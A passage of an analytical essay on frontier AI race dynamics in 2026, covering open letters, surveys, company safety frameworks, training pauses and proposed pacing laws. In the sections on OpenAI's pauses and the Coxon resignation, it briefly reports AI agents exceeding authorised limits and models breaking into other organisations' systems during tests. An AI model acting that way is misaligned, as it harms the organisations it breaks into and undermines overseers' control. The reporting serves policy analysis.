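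Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute against relying on limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques of AI are widely known and adversaries can match the frontier within months. A defence that depends on one chokepoint could fail if a single discovery made training much cheaper.

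They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their weaknesses. For biological attacks, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools, which anyone could download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders knew their own systems better. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that resilience is also the right approach to harms spread thinly across society.

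Resilience also has a collective action problem, because it needs funding and work from many agencies, companies and local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not very good at organising this. They think politicians find restrictions on AI companies tempting because one branch of government can impose them alone. But people repairing hospital computers could use the months that a restriction gains, so the two approaches can support each other.

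Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for society to adopt AI. Even if a thousand hospitals sensibly refuse an unsafe system, one criminal group can still use it against them. Dispersed decision-making protects against harms that occur only if most people agree to use a system, but it increases the danger from harms that a single actor can cause.

They also protect less if everyone faces the same pressure. In Critch's story of the production web, each company is free to keep its human managers, but the companies that keep them fall behind. Hospitals and courts face much weaker competition than software firms, so slow adoption is a more reliable safeguard there.

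Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is hardest to apply to AI companies' use of their own models. Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. An AI company can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training, with no customers to persuade and few outside rules to satisfy. The handful of companies at the frontier make the decisions about that use, however slowly everyone else adopts their models.

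## What people in and around the field say they want

Frontier AI companies may be racing because their people want powerful AI as soon as possible, or because each company expects the others to race no matter what it does. Believable promises from rivals could slow the race only if most companies would prefer that they all slow down, as in an assurance game.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace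 the frontier".

The signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved. It passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Anthropic employed 533 of the first 1,134 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Of that first group, 267 were anonymous. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

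Most employees did not sign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a first-day estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. Some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed, and some had probably not heard of the statement yet. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was notably absent from the list. The four companies with the most signatories are all American, so the list is weak evidence of what Chinese developers want.

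Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the statement as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. But the statement fits an assurance game equally well, because it doesn't address what a company would do if it knew its rivals were slowing down.

### What the signatories disagree about

Seventy signatories had added public comments by the end of the first day. Some are much more alarmed than others. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous but wants the option to slow down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a hurried reaction to a crisis.

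They also disagree about the tools. Dawn Song of Meta wants limits based on measured risk and warns against arbitrary thresholds. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems. Luke Drago, who criticised the Mechanize essay and now works at Thinking Machines, objects that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants a larger share of research devoted to safety, not less research overall. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take, and Lauren Deason of Meta asks for much more clarity about what "pacing" would mean.

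People in the field have discussed who would need to take part for coordination to work. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Alex Zhao expects American companies to coordinate fairly easily and worries more about an arms race with China. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

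Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, writes that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries can see that the others also want to slow down. That describes an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so an announcement might satisfy him. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants any slowdown to be enforceable, which would require inspectors and penalties, and to keep countries that don't take part from gaining an advantage. He seems to expect that some would cheat or stay out even if everyone else held back.

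### Two earlier letters asked for more

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the letter gathered over 33,700 signatures. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its supporters, but hardly any leaders of AI companies apart from Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July.

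In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They didn't say who should impose the ban, and neither the United States nor China has adopted one.

| Letter | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
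| March 2023 | Stop training more powerful systems for at least six months | AI companies, then governments |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Nobody by name |
| July 2026 | Develop the tools for a slowdown | The US government |

The 2026 statement would require the least of AI companies and has by far the most support inside them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complains that it understates the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi also prefers that wording but thinks many signatories would not have signed if the statement had included the word "stop".

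Lack of assurance about rivals doesn't fully explain why company leaders didn't pause in 2023. According to Business Standard, Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense to him then because the models were too weak to be very dangerous. He apparently wouldn't have wanted a pause even if everyone had joined. If he wants one now, his view of the payoffs has changed.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

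Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was one of the signatories in July. He resigned from Anthropic in September. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. On 8 September Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views.

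Four days later, Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then supported him. Business Standard calls Coxon's resignation the latest trigger for the debate, but the order of events doesn't prove that it prompted the leaders to speak.

Several of the leaders had also raised the idea of a slowdown before Coxon's posts. Altman said in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. That month, Hassabis proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Pachocki wrote about slowing down when necessary on 6 September, two days before Coxon's posts. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had recently quit with a similar warning. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Amodei said he had changed his view partly because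 AI research had accelerated since the summer. Coxon may have affected when the leaders spoke, or made it easier for them to agree in public, but nobody has separated his influence from everything else that happened that summer.

Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, so his departure probably did little to slow its training directly, and any influence he had came from the attention he drew.

### What researchers and other experts think

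For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as companies or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards.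 The estimate fell to about 7% if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount, but from a higher level, 21.5%. The experts therefore seem to consider the race one of the easier dangers to reduce. But the safer scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort, and the dispute is largely about whether they could do so while competing. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how fast they wanted AI to develop.

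The experts also rated the public and users of AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and usually rated developers a step lower. In the formal models, developers have a collective action problem only if they share the harm. By these ratings they do, but outsiders bear more of it, so an agreement that suited developers might still leave more risk than the public would accept.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey that came closer to asking about preferences. AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

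The question assumed that all projects would change speed together, so the researchers could say what they wanted without worrying about falling behind. Most of them still didn't want to slow down. That counts against the idea that the whole field was trapped in a race it disliked, at least in 2023. However, few of these researchers decide what frontier companies do, and they answered almost three years before the incidents of 2026.

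People agree much more readily to a pause that depends on evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes a scheme for such pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Someone can hold that view and still want faster progress today.

### What the American public wants

In a September 2026 poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

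Questions with only two answers produce larger majorities. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which about 80% preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Few people would choose the other option, moving fast and risking mistakes, on any subject.

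Differences in question wording make it hard to tell how much opinion has changed. In 2023, 72% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AIMS survey that year found that 49% thought AI development was too fast. The gap between those two results is 23 points, larger than the 15 points between the AIMS figure and the 64% from September 2026.

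CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can do both if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that it can give some up and still be ahead. But if Chinese citizens also insist on being ahead, no agreement can satisfy both countries. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 pollsters put the argument "better us than China" to 1,118 Americans in five different ways, and most rejected it each time.

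Voters who want a slowdown disagree about who should bring it about. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to regulate AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects AI to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who feel that way may not act even if they want slower development.

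### What people think the others want

None of these surveys asked people both whether they want a slowdown and how many others they think want one. Grace and colleagues did ask 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but the question was about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

Climate research shows what the missing question could reveal. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of 125 countries in 2024. In it, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average they thought only 43% of others in their country would.

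Suppose AI developers misjudged one another to the same degree. In the earlier two-player example, a developer holds back once it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A developer that believed the figure was 43% would race, but it would hold back if it learned that the true figure was 69%, even though nobody's wants had changed. Schulman and Klingner hope that *Pacing the Frontier* will help create this kind of shared knowledge.

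A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would test employees' willingness more directly. Its first step is to ask them whether they would publicly sign any version of a pledge to stop work that took effect only once enough people had signed. An employee who would join if half the staff did, but not if a tenth did, wants assurance that enough others will take part, while one who would keep working however many colleagues stopped does not want a slowdown enough to join it.

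### Who answers, and what an answer costs

People who are already worried about AI are more likely to answer questions about its dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. The Delphi study has a milder form of this problem, because some experts nominated themselves and only 20% of the 826 people with trackable invitations completed the survey.

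People also give up little by signing a statement. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Time, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable models. Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic gave up even less by signing the 2026 statement, since both companies supported it. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of what he wants because he gave up money, but it shows the views of only one person.

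Companies may also have commercial reasons to support pacing. Altman says OpenAI helped shape the statement's language. A leading company might welcome rules that held back its challengers. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who signed the statement, warned that companies could use regulation for their own benefit. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, and an anonymous Anthropic employee complains that many politicians still think talk of AI's capabilities might be marketing.

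Even sincere fear of rivals may be only part of the reason companies race. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament that developers think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, but that they also want to make a great deal of money, and that some would like AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca). Assurances about competitors would not weaken those last two motives.

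Public statements can also understate how many people would support restraint. In the discussion *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter says a ban on superintelligence might be "nice in theory" but won't campaign for it, partly because it seems politically infeasible. If many people stay silent for that reason, they make a ban look less popular to one another.

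## Companies that held back alone

A company that delays a model loses sales and may lose part of its lead, while employees who sign a letter give up almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026. Both had already stated in writing how much their caution would depend on their competitors.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company requires for models that could help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified those safeguards.

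One clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
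3. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

In its announcement, OpenAI summarised the clause with the words "may adjust our requirements" and gave the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism at the time.

The clause makes some sense, because refusing to help an attacker protects few people if the attacker can get the same help from another company's model. But the third condition ties the minimum standard to the least careful company. If we could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a rival 20, that condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21. Any company with a similar clause could do the same. The first condition should prevent this, but it gets easier to meet as more companies release unsafe models, because each new one adds less to the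 risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met that condition, though the public would at least find out that it had used the clause.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Before 2026, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

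Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

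The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
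| "Strong evidence" that one competitor has made a significant safety improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be strongest. The second commitment would suit an assurance game, but a single careless competitor would cancel it. If Anthropic had four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it.

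In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes "significant responsibility for this change" says the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". If the commitment was that flexible, rivals had less reason to rely on it than they may have thought. But by dropping it before any rival had forced it to, Anthropic also gave up whatever reassurance the commitment had provided.

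In return, the company promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and roughly yearly third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. These give outsiders more information but don't oblige Anthropic to stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of the listed situations applies. The company's delays later that year seem to have been voluntary decisions of this kind.

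### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents in which its AI agents went beyond what the company had authorised. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company said on 18 August 2026 it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

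After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month because its researchers had safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

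OpenAI missed an October launch because it shelved the model, but it hasn't quantified the loss. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) guesses that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, whatever its rivals do. In the five-developer example, it resembles a developer that stops because racing would do it more harm than good. These pauses show that a frontier company will stop when its own systems alarm it, but not that it will accept a loss to make everyone safer. They also show that a company can pause briefly and remain competitive, since OpenAI launched a leading model within weeks of the first pause.

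### Anthropic delays its next training run

Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later estimated that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer critical of Anthropic.

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures, which some news reports conflated. One was to delay the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026),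 Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the existing classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring.

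The third measure was an experiment to slow recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day wait sets a company back by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, waiting two weeks would set them back about two days, and waiting 90 days would set them back 15. If it would double their speed, a two-week wait would set them back seven days. The rule therefore slows a company more as its models get better at AI research, which is when a delay would be most useful. It also gives people time to study each new model before it helps to build the next.

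The staff transfers may be a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But as the earlier calculation showed, a company acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If a rival had already caught up with Anthropic by November, the decision would have set Anthropic back six weeks while hardly delaying the frontier.

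### What rivals released meanwhile

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, but restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

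In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Other companies released models around that time. In China, Xiaomi released its open-weight MiMo-V2.6 models in September, SiliconANGLE reported. Musk's company had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, shortly before OpenAI announced its first pause.

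Anthropic and OpenAI also kept launching products between their own delays:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused more training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Argon |
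| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced its training delay |

These dates don't show that Google sped up because OpenAI had paused. Companies usually prepare a major model for months, so Google had probably started work on Gemini 4 well before September. But Google didn't wait, and customers who wanted a new frontier model that autumn could get one from Google or Anthropic.

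Several companies held something back within a few months of each other, but they may not have been following one another's example. OpenAI and Meta both cited problems with their own systems, and a common cause, such as models becoming harder to control, would produce the same pattern.

### What outsiders could check

The public can confirm a hold on releases fairly easily by seeing whether the model is on sale, but a training delay is much harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

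Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to investors. On 30 November, with the shares already trading, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible policy. Tech Trenches sees this as one fact presented differently to suit two audiences.

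The earlier disclosure makes the announcement look less bold but the delay more credible. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus can't establish whether the company gave up much. A commenter called Archimedes, responding to StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have given up very little by delaying.

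Two other commenters think Anthropic is unlikely to have faked the delay. Jacob Young expects that an employee would expose it. Afterimage argues that Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain if it cheated now, but that cheating might become tempting if superintelligence were only months away. The same risk appears in the models of repeated games.

The share price doesn't help measure the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors had been able to read about the delay since October. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day, because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

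Critics also complain that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's stock market debut. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions the continuing releases. Selling finished models is compatible with pacing and helps a company afford a delay. But Anthropic launched these products before its listing, while most of the cost of the training delay will come later.

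The 14-day rule is the hardest measure to check. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, as when a method makes it follow instructions more reliably. According to Tech Trenches, the essay doesn't say that anyone will record which research used a new model or publish the results. An outsider working inside the company could do both.

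### Testing the race to the top

Amodei thinks a company that holds back can influence its rivals as well as delay its own models. In what he calls a "race to the top", the company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and recruits who favour the practice then press rivals to adopt it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also copy safety methods that others publish.

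Some of this copying between companies' safety policies is documented. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced capability reports, which describe what a model can do, and safeguards reports, which describe its protections. Six months later OpenAI adopted both, and it notes the parallel with Anthropic's policy in a footnote to its framework. The reports were only partly new to OpenAI, which had already published something like a capability report under the name "Preparedness Scorecard". In another footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

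A company can easily follow a rival in publishing reports. Accepting embedded evaluators is harder, because these outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's and can see things it would rather hide. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as well as SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson.

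Altman's quick promise is what Amodei's theory predicts, but it has other possible explanations. METR had already investigated one of OpenAI's incidents in August, so OpenAI had a reason to accept outside scrutiny before Anthropic made its commitment. The White House accord of 29 September also encouraged similar steps. To match Anthropic, OpenAI would have to go beyond a promise, give its evaluators comparable access and let them publish what they found.

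METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms matter. METR spent 12 August to 29 October reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. On 5 November it reported that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had about doubled from a year earlier. An outsider could hardly have made that estimate without access. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A rival could therefore adopt embedded evaluators in name and let them reveal even less.

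The best test would be whether a competitor postpones a training run because Anthropic did. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. In it, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. It suggests that companies will match each other's statements, which is much easier than giving up six weeks of training.

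In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea of recruits spreading good practices. But he says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, which gives the company they turn down a false idea of what recruits want. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

### Does leading speed up the race?

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic runs two races at once. It keeps building more capable models to influence the industry, and its rivals respond by building more capable ones too. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. He also points out that Amodei himself says the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

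Other people who care about AI safety have reached similar conclusions. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they believed it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

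METR's estimate suggests that the six-week delay would offset only part of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic improved its models at twice the previous year's speed for 46 weeks and stopped completely for the other six, it would still make 77% more progress than the year before. At the low end of METR's range, which is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, it would make 15% more. The delay's effect is probably smaller than this calculation assumes, because Anthropic postponed only pretraining and continued other research.

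RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the company with a different calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first, but only 60% if anyone else does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet. He thinks a company with these beliefs should ask everyone to slow down but keep pace with them if they refuse, and he reads Amodei's position that way.

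His argument leaves out Anthropic's effect on the other companies. Suppose Anthropic stays in the race and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, which raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. The world would still be safer if Anthropic dropped out if the extra competition made every company hurry and lowered each one's chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points. Nobody has measured either Anthropic's safety advantage or the harm from hurrying.

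The people making this judgement also have a stake in the answer. Afterimage suspects that Amodei considers the danger very low if his own company reaches superintelligence first. The leaders of other companies may feel the same about theirs. Each would then have a safety reason to keep racing, although at most one company can be the safest.

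## Attempts at joint action

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training in the autumn of 2026, and both then asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. Such rules help only if they cover the companies that would otherwise go ahead while others hold back, and if each company can check whether the others are complying. By early December the United States had a voluntary accord and a few state laws, the European Union had a stronger law, and the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk, but none of these limited how fast a company could advance.

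### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators lasting access to its work. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

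The first step is the only one a company can take alone. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this doesn't outline any policy.

The evaluators could make the second step easier, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if their rivals would soon notice a breach. But evaluators can't reassure those rivals if they report only to the company they inspect.

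Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, when he called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In September he added that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. His essay of 30 November returned to legislation and set out five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

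1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
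4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignored it could endanger the public.

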